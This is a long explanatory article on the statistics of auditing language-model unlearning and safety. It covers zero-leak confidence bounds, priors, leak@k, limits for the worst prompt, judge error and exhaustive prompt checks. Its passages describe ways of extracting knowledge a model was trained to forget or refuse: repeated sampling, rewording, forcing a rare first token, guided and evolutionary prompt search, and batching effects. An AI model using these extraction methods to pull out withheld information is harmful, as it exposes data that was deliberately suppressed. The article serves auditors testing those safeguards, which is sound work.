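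The case against informative priors is strongest when whoever chooses the prior has an interest in the result. *Bayesian estimation with informative priors is indistinguishable from data falsification* argues that using an informative prior is formally equivalent to adding invented data to the sample. Suppose a developer is confident in its unlearning method and chooses Beta(1, 999), the prior that Winkler and colleagues used for Casey's test. Someone who started with a uniform prior would reach this distribution after 998 failed attempts. The developer's 95% bound is 0.299% before any relearning run and 0.296% after all 10 runs fail. The developer can truthfully report a 95% credible bound of 0.30% "after testing", although the test barely changed the bound. With the uniform prior, the same 10 runs give a bound of 23.8%.

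In Casey's case the same prior did little harm, because 13,000 real results outweighed it. "Falsification" is also too strong a word for a prior that the developer states openly, since readers can substitute their own. And honest prior information about relearning need not favour the developer. Suppose an auditor starts from a uniform prior and knows of three comparable runs on similar models, all of which brought the knowledge back. If the auditor counts those runs in full, the prior becomes Beta(4, 1), and the posterior mean after 10 failures is 27%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior alone.

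It is therefore more useful to ask how strong a prior the conclusion needs. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) takes a similar approach, in which an expert judges whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible instead of specifying a full prior. To claim a success rate below 1% after 10 failed runs, a developer using a Beta(1, b) prior needs b to be at least 289. That is equivalent to 288 failed runs beyond the 10 carried out. A reader can then judge whether the developer's other evidence is as strong as those extra runs would be.

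### A success rate of exactly zero

Every proper Beta distribution is continuous, so it gives zero probability to any single point, including p = 0. An auditor who starts from a Beta prior has therefore already ruled out the claim that attempts never succeed, and failed attempts can't change this. Even if the posterior puts 99.99% of its probability below one in a million, it still gives that claim zero probability.

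Wagenmakers and colleagues explain the same problem with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, yet under Laplace's analysis the probability that it holds without exception is still zero. To allow for such laws, one has to give the exact value a probability of its own. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace this idea to Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys around 1920, and credit Haldane with the first explicit mixture of a point and a continuous distribution, in 1932. (This is a different proposal from the Beta(0, 0) prior that bears his name.)

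For an unlearned model, Haldane's mixture would put half of the prior probability on p = 0 and spread the other half uniformly. The probability of n failures is 1 if p = 0 and 1/(n + 1) if p is uniform. The failures therefore raise the odds that p = 0 from 1 to n + 1, so the posterior probability that p = 0 is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 99.9% after the 1,000 failed answers and 92% after 10 failed relearning runs.

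An auditor should be suspicious of that second figure. Ten failures are strong evidence against success rates like 50% or 80%, which make up most of the uniform half of the prior, but almost none against a rate of 0.1%. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula for less extreme alternatives: if the second half of the prior is Beta(1, α) instead of uniform, n failures multiply the odds that p = 0 by n/α + 1. With α = 1,000, which gives a leaking model an expected leak rate of about 0.1%, 10 failures raise the probability that p = 0 from 50% to 50.2%, and 1,000 raise it to 67%. The auditor gets a positive probability for p = 0 only by assuming one in advance, and the final figure depends heavily on the assumed alternative.

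For sampled answers, p = 0 is also an odd hypothesis. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so even a model that never saw the forget set would eventually state a fact from that set. A leak rate of exactly zero would require something like a filter or a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens, and neither would show that the weights no longer encode the fact.

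### Comparing two success rates

An auditor can avoid a prior over the whole range of p by comparing two specific values. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July preprint about tests for harmful output, takes this approach. Let p₁ be an elevated success rate that would worry the auditor and p₀ an acceptable one. After n independent failures, the ratio of the probabilities of that result is

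Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of p₁ against p₀ by this likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, p₀.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench, and compares an elevated rate of 0.1% with an acceptable rate of 0.05%. If all 520 attempts fail, the likelihood ratio of the elevated rate to the acceptable rate is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still give the elevated rate a probability of about 44%. If both rates are ten times higher, 520 failures give a ratio of about 0.07, which is substantial evidence for the acceptable rate.

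For any fixed number of attempts, then, there is a success rate below which a clean record is no longer informative. Kaur defines this boundary by three choices: the largest feasible number of attempts N, the ratio r between the acceptable and elevated rates, and a threshold τ that Λ must reach. The boundary is approximately

−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 attempts, an acceptable rate half the elevated one, and a requirement only that the odds halve, the boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 72,000. Kaur calls certification by clean results below this rate infeasible in principle at anything like current budgets. But the limit of 100,000 attempts is an assumption, and an auditor with cheap sampling and an automatic judge could make more. The limit is much tighter for relearning runs. If a laboratory can afford 100 of them, the boundary is about 1.4%.

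Kaur then compared the sizes of eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to exclude a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, but even the largest, with 2,100, falls short of the 2,995 needed to exclude 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time. These results depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur treats the prompts as independent, and warns that if they are related, the suites can exclude less than these calculations suggest.

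A single failure can also be strong evidence. Kaur replaces p₁ and p₀ with the rates at which a whole attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe and a safe model. If it succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe model and 10% against the safe one, one failure changes the odds by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, one failure changes them by a factor of only 1.5. To estimate the higher rate, the auditor has to try the procedure on a model known to have the capability. In an unlearning audit, the original model is an obvious candidate, although it may be much easier to attack than an unlearned model that still holds the knowledge.

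The prior matters again when the auditor chooses τ. Kaur derives τ = 1/(L·O₀), where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, and O₀ is the prior odds that the rate is elevated. With L = 100 and rates of 0.1% against 0.05%, an auditor with even prior odds needs 9,204 failures. Prior odds of nine to one in favour of the elevated rate raise this to about 13,600, and odds of nine to one against it lower the number to about 4,800. A developer who starts at a hundred to one against needs none, because τ is then 1 and the decision to release is made before the test. If the auditor reports Λ for stated values of p₁ and p₀, regulators and critics can each apply their own odds to it.

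## Repeated sampling from fixed prompts

The zero-success bound assumes that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. An auditor meets both conditions almost exactly by sending a model the same prompt many times and sampling its output tokens at random.

### One prompt, one success rate

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token accordingly. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these probabilities:

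P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The judge divides all possible answers into leaks and harmless answers, and the success rate p for this prompt is the sum of P(y | x) over the leaks. The sum has too many terms to compute, but it has a definite value once the auditor fixes the weights, prompt, decoding settings and judge. Each sampled answer is then a Bernoulli trial with success probability p. The trials are independent if every answer starts from a new conversation and new random numbers. They are not independent if the auditor reuses a random seed or queries a service that returns cached answers.

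Two decoding settings matter most. The *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, so a low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer still. *Top-p sampling* draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9. Changing either setting changes the success rate. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from one model to one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A bound computed from the samples at 0.7 would not apply to a user who can raise the temperature.

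Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding adds no information, because p is either 0 or 1 and a single answer shows which. But a harmless greedy answer is very weak evidence about what sampling would produce. Suppose that at the decisive point in an answer, the model assigns a probability of 60% to a wrong name and 40% to the forgotten name. Sampling would then reveal the forgotten name in about two answers out of five, although greedy decoding never would.

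### Leaks that greedy decoding misses

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to this problem. They sample n answers to one prompt, count the leaks S, and report the upper limit

B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

where B(q; a, b) is the point below which a Beta(a, b) distribution has probability q. They call this the *binary leakage bound*. It is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, and with S = 0 it reduces to the zero-success bound u.

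Scholten and colleagues tested repeated sampling on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had altered to forget Harry Potter. Each test question about the books has a keyword, and an answer counts as a leak if it contains that keyword. The model appeared to have forgotten the books when it was judged by its greedy answers. When Scholten and colleagues sampled answers instead, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

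Scholten and colleagues normally drew 1,024 answers to each question and worked at 99% confidence, so small samples don't explain the high upper bounds. For a bound to exceed 10% with that many answers, the model must have given the keyword in at least about 80 of them, or roughly 8%. Some of these answers may have been guesses, since a keyword match doesn't show where the word came from.

If a question had produced no leaks in 1,024 answers, the upper bound would have been 0.45% at the paper's confidence level, or 0.29% at 95%. Both bounds would apply only to that question, with top-p sampling at 0.9 and answers of at most 64 tokens.

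Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 1. For such scores, Scholten and colleagues put an upper bound on the probability that an answer scores above a threshold x by adding a margin of √(ln(1/α) / 2n) to the observed share of answers above x. For 1,024 answers at 99% confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so even if no answer scores above x, the upper bound is 4.7%, about ten times the binary bound. The margin is this wide because it covers every possible threshold. An auditor who chooses a single threshold before the test can count every answer above it as a leak and use the binary bound.

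Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines a model's answers only for fixed inputs, so it can't assess the answers to every prompt a user might write.

### Drawing many answers to each question

An attacker can ask the same question many times and needs only one answer that leaks the unlearned knowledge. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk with the metric leak@k, which is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k independent draws, averaged over prompts. With a yes-or-no judge, leak@k for a single prompt is the probability of at least one leak in k answers, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that one answer leaks.

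To estimate it, they sample n = 200 answers to each prompt and count the leaks, c. The estimate for that prompt is the probability that k of the 200 answers, chosen at random, include at least one leak:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimate is unbiased, and it uses all 200 answers instead of only the first k.

Leak@k is a best estimate, though, not an upper limit. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimate is zero for every k. But the zero-success bound after those 200 failures is 1.5% per answer, which allows up to an 85% chance of at least one leak in 128 further answers. A single leak among the 200 would raise the estimate for k = 128 from zero to 64%. An auditor who reports leak@k for a prompt with no leaks should therefore also report the upper bound.

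The study, which Reisizadeh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers three benchmarks. On TOFU, they asked 400 questions about 20 invented authors. MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news articles, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology. They used values of k from 1 to 128. The figures below are for TOFU, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. A small language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

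| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 32 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| NPO with an entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
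| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

NPO is a widely used unlearning method that trains the model to make the forget set's answers less likely, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it. Scholten and colleagues proposed the entropy penalty to reduce leaks under sampling by making the model's answers to forget-set questions less varied. In this test, using the penalty led to slightly more leakage than plain NPO.

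The retrained model never saw the forget set, yet the judge marked its answers right 17% of the time, and credited it with at least one right answer to 62% of the questions after 128 tries. These "leaks" can't be memories of the forget set. Some are probably lucky guesses, because many TOFU questions ask for something like an author's genre, and others may be errors by the judge. The same thing happened on MUSE-News. For a question about which number will replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, the retrained model's 64 answers included the correct one, 669.

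An auditor can't expect zero successes on questions like these, even from a perfectly unlearned model. The original model also answered correctly only 29% of the time, just 12 percentage points above a model that never learned the facts. In the hypothetical audit, even one leak would be informative because the original model knew all 50 facts and nobody could guess them.

The table also shows that questions differ greatly in how often they leak. For NPO, 32 answers revealed a leak for only 63% of questions. If every question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, 20 answers would have revealed a leak for 99% of them. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that methods generally keep the same ranking as the number of answers grows, but their figures include an exception. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one answer per question, but more often with 128.

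An average can hide this variation. In one comparison, greedy decoding produced no leaks on 81% of the questions and leaks on the other 19%. With sampling, the first group's leak rate rose from zero to 10.7% of answers, while the second group's fell from 100% to 62.4%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate rose only from 19% to 20.5%.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers during unlearning and adds any leaks to the forget set. They describe the result on TOFU as "no information leakage", but their figures show a leak for about 4% of questions within 128 answers. RULE also trains on the test questions. New samples still give a fair estimate of the leak rate for those questions, but the rate may differ for other wordings.

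Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, TOFU leakage hardly grew with k even at a temperature of 1.0, because so few tokens remained to choose from. Leakage rose clearly with k when top-p was 1.0, even at a temperature of 0.2. An auditor who doesn't know which settings an attacker can use should therefore include top-p at 1.0 in the tests.

One question that Reisizadeh and colleagues analyzed suggests how leaks arise. The forgotten fact was the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. They sampled 500 answers to each question in this analysis, and two of the answers to this one leaked the price. In those two answers, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of about 18% after the pound sign, and by the last digit, the probability of the correct one had reached 86%. The model rarely started on the right answer, but once it had, it was likely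 to finish it. At a leak rate of 2 in 500, a test of 20 answers would find no leak about 92% of the time.

A model can also show no leaks because it fails to give coherent answers. On WMDP, the model unlearned with NPO produced gibberish when asked open questions, so it received a leak score of zero. An auditor should check that a model with no leaks still answers other questions sensibly.

### Lower bounds from a guided search

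When no attempt succeeds, the lower bound of the Clopper–Pearson interval is always zero, so sampling alone can't show that leaks are possible. Nazeri and colleagues developed a way to get a lower bound above zero. They studied harmful answers in general rather than unlearning, but the statistical problem is the same.

Their method treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. A program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harmful text, based on their probabilities and on patterns in the model's internal activations. When the judge flags a branch as harmful, the program adds that branch's exact probability to a running total. The total can never exceed the true rate p, however badly the search goes, because it contains only part of the harmful probability. Unlike a confidence bound, this lower bound is certain if the judge is right.

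Nazeri and colleagues compared this search with ordinary sampling on three modestly sized models, allowing each method 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers in any of the comparisons they tabulate. The upper bounds on the probability of a harmful answer under sampling ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%, using the two-sided formula 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) at 95% confidence. These bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 11 to 95 answers, depending on their length. In the formula, n must be the number of answers, even if the test's computation is measured in tokens.

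The search produced lower bounds above zero in almost every case, and the highest was about 1.3 in a million. For one prompt and setting, the lower bound was 6 in 10 million and the upper bound was 4.9%. The true rate could be anywhere in this range, and the upper bound is about 80,000 times the lower bound.

They conclude that harmful answers found in this way show that a model cannot be certified as safe. This is too strict for an attacker who can only sample. One of their lower bounds is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and if the true rate were that low, the attacker would be very unlikely to get a harmful answer in any realistic number of queries. The search matters more as an attack. Someone who can read the model's token probabilities can choose a rare first token and let the model continue, so a bound on the success rate of random sampling doesn't apply to them. In the driving-test example, they could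 supply "£4" and let the model complete the price.

### The average prompt and the worst prompt

The hypothetical audit has 20 answers to each of 50 prompts, and experiments like those on TOFU show that the 50 success rates may be very different. Let them be p₁ to p₅₀, with average p̄. The probability that all 1,000 answers fail is

(1 − p₁)²⁰ · (1 − p₂)²⁰ · … · (1 − p₅₀)²⁰.

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are all equal. The probability above is therefore at most (1 − p̄)¹⁰⁰⁰. If the average rate were above 0.30%, the chance of 1,000 failures would be below 5%, whatever the individual rates. So the 0.30% bound holds for the average over these 50 prompts, and it is more conservative when the rates are unequal.

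The bound is a weak guarantee for any single fact. Suppose one prompt leaks in 10% of its answers and the other 49 never leak. The average leak rate is 0.2%, well within the bound, and the audit has a 12% chance of finding no leak. An attacker who sends that prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting the fact.

To bound the rate for the worst prompt, the auditor can use only the 20 answers to that prompt, which give an upper bound of 13.9%. The auditor doesn't need to know which prompt is worst if all 1,000 answers fail. If any prompt had a rate above 13.9%, its 20 answers would all fail less than 5% of the time, so all 1,000 answers would also fail less than 5% of the time. The 13.9% bound therefore holds for all 50 prompts together.

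This changes if some prompts leak. Suppose the auditor finds leaks for 45 prompts, sets those facts aside for further unlearning, and claims that the other five have rates of at most 13.9%. Those five were selected because they had no leaks. If all 50 prompts had a true rate just above 13.9%, each would still have about a 5% chance of 20 failures. On average, two or three prompts would have no leaks, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. The auditor would then wrongly report a limit of 13.9% for each prompt without leaks.

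The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of comparisons. With 50 prompts, each may have an error probability of only 0.1%, so the limit for a prompt with 20 failures becomes

1 − 0.001^(1/20) = 29.2%.

The chance that at least one of the 50 prompts gets a limit that is too low is then at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%. The 5% has to be divided by the number of prompts tested, not the number that showed no leaks.

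| Claim at 95% confidence | Limit with 20 answers per prompt | Answers needed in total for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 50 prompts, if no prompt leaks | 0.30% | 300 |
| Worst of the 50 prompts, if no prompt leaks | 13.9% | 14,950 |
| Each prompt without a leak, if others leak | 29.2% | 34,400 |

Most of the extra answers are needed because each prompt is tested separately. The correction itself multiplies the number of answers by only about 2.3, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 1,024 answers to each prompt, as in Scholten and colleagues' experiments, the corrected limit for 50 prompts would be 0.67%.

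The average is the relevant figure for someone who picks one of these questions at random, such as an ordinary user who stumbles on a forgotten fact. A person whose home address is in the forget set instead needs a bound for the prompts that ask about them, which clean results on prompts about other people don't provide.

### Sampling the wording as well

All these limits apply to the prompts as the auditor wrote them, and different wording can change the result. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, used NPO to make a model forget some of the TOFU authors, then asked for the "full name" of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The model gave a wrong name. When they asked for the "complete name of the imaginary author" and wrote the date differently, it gave the correct name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

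Their evaluation therefore samples both the question and the answer. A second language model rewrites the original question in n ways, and the unlearned model gives m answers to each version. The evaluation then computes a single bound of the kind Scholten and colleagues use from the scores of all n × m answers.

For a test with no leaks, this pooled bound means the same as the average in the 50-prompt audit. Suppose an auditor asks for one fact in 20 wordings and gets 50 failed answers to each. The average rate over those wordings is at most 0.30%, but the limit for the worst of them is 5.8%. An attacker who finds the best wording will keep using it, so the second figure is more relevant. Neither figure covers wordings the auditor didn't try. For those, the number of wordings tested matters more than the number of answers.

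Cheng and colleagues keep a rewritten question only if the unlearned model's answers to it are, on average, at least as probable as its answers to the original question. They chose this rule because they found that the model tends to leak more on questions where it gives its own answers a high probability; for most forget-set items, the correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8. Selecting wordings that are more likely to leak makes the test stricter. It also changes the attack distribution, so a bound from such a test applies to the selected wordings and not to paraphrases in general.

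Cheng and colleagues report that their evaluation uncovers more leakage than earlier methods. This is partly a result of their design, which requires a good evaluation to score at least as high as the original question alone. The Kuwait City example is stronger evidence, because the same model omits a name under one wording and gives it under another.

### Leaks that the judge misses

The hypothetical audit has so far assumed that the judge makes no errors. If the judge catches a share t of real leaks, the upper bound rises from u to u/t. With a judge that catches 90% of leaks, the upper bound rises from 0.30% to 0.33% for the average prompt and from 13.9% to 15.5% for the worst prompt.

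In practice the auditor has to estimate t, and the estimate is uncertain. Suppose the auditor collects 100 known leaks from the original model and the judge recognises 90. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% error probability for each of the two limits. The 90 successes out of 100 give a lower limit of 82.4% for t, and the 1,000 failed answers give an upper limit of 0.37% for the reported rate. Dividing 0.37% by 82.4% gives an upper limit of 0.45% for the true leak rate, about 1.5 times the original 0.30%.

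The calculation also assumes that the judge catches leaks at the same rate on every prompt. A keyword judge may recognise 49 of the 50 facts perfectly and always miss the last one, for instance because the model spells a foreign name differently from the answer key. Its average catch rate would be 98%, but it would provide no evidence about the last fact. If leaks are concentrated on the prompts where the judge is weakest, dividing by its average catch rate gives a limit that is too low. Dividing by the lowest catch rate for any prompt is safer, but measuring that rate requires known leaks for each fact.

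The choice of judge affects both kinds of error. On WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues found a case in which the unlearned model chose the wrong multiple-choice option but revealed the sensitive information when it answered in its own words. A judge that scored only the chosen option would have missed the leak. Word-overlap scores can instead count a wrong answer as recovered knowledge. For a TOFU author who writes historical fiction, the answer that she "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy" received a ROUGE-L score of 0.8 because it repeated most of the reference sentence.

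False alarms can make a clean record almost impossible. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a model that never leaks has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 answers without a flag. A person can review the flagged answers and dismiss the false alarms, but any real leaks the reviewer dismisses by mistake count as missed, so t has to describe the judge and the reviewer together.

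## Experiments that checked every prompt in a finite set

An auditor who tries 20 wordings of a question doesn't know how the model would have answered the others, so can't tell how much the test missed. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, published in September 2026, Chao Feng and Burkhard Stiller of the University of Zurich avoided this problem by using lists of prompts short enough to test in full. They recorded the answer to every prompt, then calculated how often a smaller test would have missed the known leaks.

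### Planted secrets and 4,096 prompts

Feng and Stiller gave each invented secret a label, such as the access code for "Project-K". Each secret is a string of 16 characters drawn from a set of 32 letters and digits, which allows about 10²⁴ possibilities, so a model can't produce one by luck. They used fine-tuning to teach the models the secrets and the refusals described earlier. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had already tested auditing methods on models trained to hide known secrets.

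The complete check used two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each at three levels of refusal training. The lowest level covered direct requests for the secret and questions about its attributes. The next added requests for the secret in encoded form, and the highest added harmless questions on related subjects. There were eight secrets for each of the six model versions, making 48 secret-version pairs.

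Every prompt has four parts: a role or story that frames the request, the request itself, the form the answer should take, and some circumstance that adds pressure. Each part has eight options, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts for each secret. Feng and Stiller made sure no prompt contained the secret or a close copy of it, because their judge would also count a secret that the model had copied from the prompt.

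An attempt here is one prompt with one greedy answer. When the researchers sent the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt, and the other 18 leaked on none. The unmodified models, which had never seen the secrets, leaked nothing in 65,536 answers.

Of the 30 leaking pairs, one leaked on 722 of its 4,096 prompts, half leaked on 11 or fewer, and four leaked on only one. Seven pairs accounted for 85% of all leaks.

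### The limit when no prompt repeats

Suppose that w of the N prompts on a list leak, and that an auditor draws B different prompts at random. There are C(N, B) possible draws, and C(N − w, B) of them avoid every leaking prompt. The chance of finding no leak is therefore

C(N − w, B) / C(N, B).

This is the zero-success case of the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement. If the auditor tests 256 of 4,096 prompts, each leaking prompt has a 15/16 probability of going untested, so the probability that all w go untested is approximately (15/16)ʷ.

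As with the zero-success bound u, the auditor finds the upper limit on w by excluding every value that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The probability that 256 draws miss every leaking prompt is 5.05% if 46 prompts leak and 4.73% if 47 do. The 95% upper limit is therefore 46 leaking prompts, or 1.12% of the list. An auditor who might draw the same prompt twice would use the earlier formula for u, which gives 1.16%, or 47 prompts.

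The two limits are close because 256 is a small part of 4,096. They move apart as the auditor works through the list.

| Clean draws from 4,096 prompts | Chance of missing a single leaking prompt, without repeats | 95% limit on leaking prompts, without repeats | 95% limit, with repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.75% | 46 | 47 |
| 1,024 | 75% | 10 | 11 |
| 2,048 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 3,892 | 4.98% | 0 | 3 |
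| 4,096 | 0% | 0 | 2 |

An auditor who draws 4,096 times with repeats allowed leaves about 37% of the prompts untested, so that limit never reaches certainty. Both limits require random draws from a list that the auditor fixed beforehand. If some of the drawn prompts leak, the auditor needs a full interval for w. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives an exact method and software for computing it.

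### Leaks that 256 draws miss

Feng and Stiller applied the formula to the true number of leaking prompts in each pair. An auditor who tries 16 random prompts per pair would be expected to miss every leak in 81% of the leaking pairs. With 256 prompts per pair, the auditor would still be expected to miss every leak in 41% of them, or about 12 of the 30.

| Leaking prompts in the pair | Number of pairs | Chance that 256 draws miss them all | Expected number of pairs missed |
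|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 94% | 3.8 |
| 2 to 7 | 9 | 64% to 88% | 6.7 |
| 11 to 39 | 7 | 8% to 49% | 1.7 |
| 48 to 53 | 3 | 3% to 4% | 0.1 |
| 137 to 722 | 7 | about 0.01% or less | 0.0 |

The 95% limit applies to the share of prompts that leak, so a 41% miss rate does not contradict it. After 256 draws without a leak, the auditor can claim that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. This claim is true for 20 of the 30 leaking pairs, which have at most 39 leaking prompts each. It is false for the other ten, but they have so many leaking prompts that 256 draws would almost always find one.

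If an auditor tested all 48 pairs in this way, about 30 would show no leaks. These would be the 18 pairs that don't leak on any prompt in the list and about 12 whose leaks the test missed. Reporting that at most 46 prompts (1.12%) leak would be wrong for about 0.1 of those 30 pairs on average, while reporting that no prompts leak would be wrong for about 12.

These proportions depend on the mix of models. In the earlier example of 1,000 models that all leaked at 0.5%, every limit from a clean test was wrong. Here the limits from clean tests are nearly always right because most of the pairs that pass have very few or no leaking prompts.

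A pair with one leaking prompt has an average leak rate of 0.024% over the list, far below the auditor's limit. That one prompt can be enough for an attacker, because decoding is greedy and anyone who sends it under the same conditions gets the secret. An attacker with the same list could try every prompt in 68 minutes at one per second.

Ruling out even one leaking prompt takes far more tests than putting an upper bound on the average leak rate. For a 95% chance of finding a leak among a pair's 4,096 prompts, the auditor must test 569 of them if 20 leak, 1,426 if seven leak, and 3,892 if only one leaks. In the last case, only 204 prompts remain, so the auditor might as well test those too. If the hypothetical audit had a list of 4,096 wordings for each of its 50 facts, a complete check would take 204,800 answers. Feng and Stiller collected almost as many, 196,608, in each pass over their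 48 pairs.

### Choosing prompts with feedback

An auditor could also use earlier results to choose the next prompt. Feng and Stiller tested a rule that favours prompts whose parts have appeared more often in leaking prompts. For example, if one way of framing the request has produced several leaks, the rule selects more prompts with that framing. They ran the rule on the stored results, but gave it only the results for prompts it had already selected.

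After 256 prompts, the rule had found 27.6% of a pair's leaking prompts on average, compared with an expected 6.25% for random draws. But it found no leak in 43% of the leaking pairs, slightly more than the 41% expected from random draws. The rule has no information about which parts matter until it finds a first leak, which is enough to detect the pair. Before then, it selects the same prompts for every pair, apart from random tie-breaks.

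A third rule, which spread its choices evenly over the options without using the results, also missed 43% of the leaking pairs. The figures for both rules are medians over ten runs with different tie-breaks. Individual runs with feedback missed 37% to 50% of the pairs, and those without missed 30% to 50%. When Feng and Stiller gave the two models equal weight, the medians were 43% with feedback and 38% without. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that yes-or-no feedback helps an auditor detect more leaking pairs, though it doesn't show that the rules are equally good.

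The extra leaks would still help a developer repair the model, since they show which kinds of request get past the refusals.

### Longer searches

Feedback that measures partial progress can help before the first full leak. In a separate experiment, Feng and Stiller used a search program that combines and alters prompts over many generations. The program started from three templates and selected for prompts whose answers contained longer unbroken pieces of the secret. An answer with eight consecutive characters of the secret scored higher than one with two, though both counted as failures. The experiment covered 423 pairs in 57 model versions from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families.

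| Prompts tried per pair | Secrets not recovered, average over model versions |
|---|---|
| 16 | 82% |
| 32 | 76% |
| 64 | 70% |
| 128 | 61% |
| 256 | 51% |

Each doubling of the search recovered additional secrets, and the last two doublings recovered more than the first two, with no sign that the search was running out of secrets. An auditor who stopped after 16 prompts would have recorded failures for many pairs that a longer run of the same program would have broken. The zero-success bound doesn't apply to those failures, because the program chose its prompts based on earlier answers.

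Recovery differed greatly between models. For GLM-4-9B at its usual numerical precision, the share of secrets not recovered fell only from 81% to 76%. For a version of Qwen3-14B with four-bit weights, the share fell from 72% to 29%.

The program also had an advantage over most attackers because it scored each answer by comparing it with the true secret, which an outside attacker usually doesn't know. Unlearning auditors know the forget set, so they too can run a stronger search than most attackers could. Even so, the search missed secrets that other prompts could extract. Of the 30 pairs that Feng and Stiller both searched and checked completely, the search failed on 15 after 256 prompts. Ten of those 15 leaked in response to at least one of the 4,096 prompts on the list.

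The reverse happened once, when the search recovered a secret from a version of Qwen3-8B that had not leaked it on any of the 4,096 prompts sent one at a time. Checking every prompt on that list had therefore missed a secret the model still contained.

### The effect of batching

Language-model software often processes prompts in batches to save time. Feng and Stiller ran the complete check both one prompt at a time and in batches of eight. The batched run found 31 leaking pairs instead of 30. The additional pair, which leaked on just one prompt, was the same Qwen3-8B pair from which the search had recovered the secret.

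The total number of leaks hardly changed, from 2,485 to 2,489, but of the 2,658 cases in which a prompt leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. A likely explanation is that batching changes the rounding of numbers inside the model. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then continues from a different token. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two runs also used different code.

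Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, because Feng and Stiller repeated the whole one-at-a-time check in the same order and every answer matched the first run. The result of a complete check therefore applies only to the model when the software runs it in the same way. Commercial services often batch requests from different customers, so an answer could depend on other customers' requests. A clean check on the auditor's own computer may not hold for such a service, even with the same weights and prompts.

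### What carries over to unlearned models

The formula for missing w leaking prompts applies to any fixed list, but the 41% figure depends on how many prompts leaked in these particular pairs. Feng and Stiller planted secrets and trained models to refuse requests for them, without trying to remove the secrets. Unlearning may leave fewer or more leaking prompts, and the number cannot be inferred from this experiment. If it leaves only a few per fact, a random test of 256 prompts will miss most of them, as it did here.

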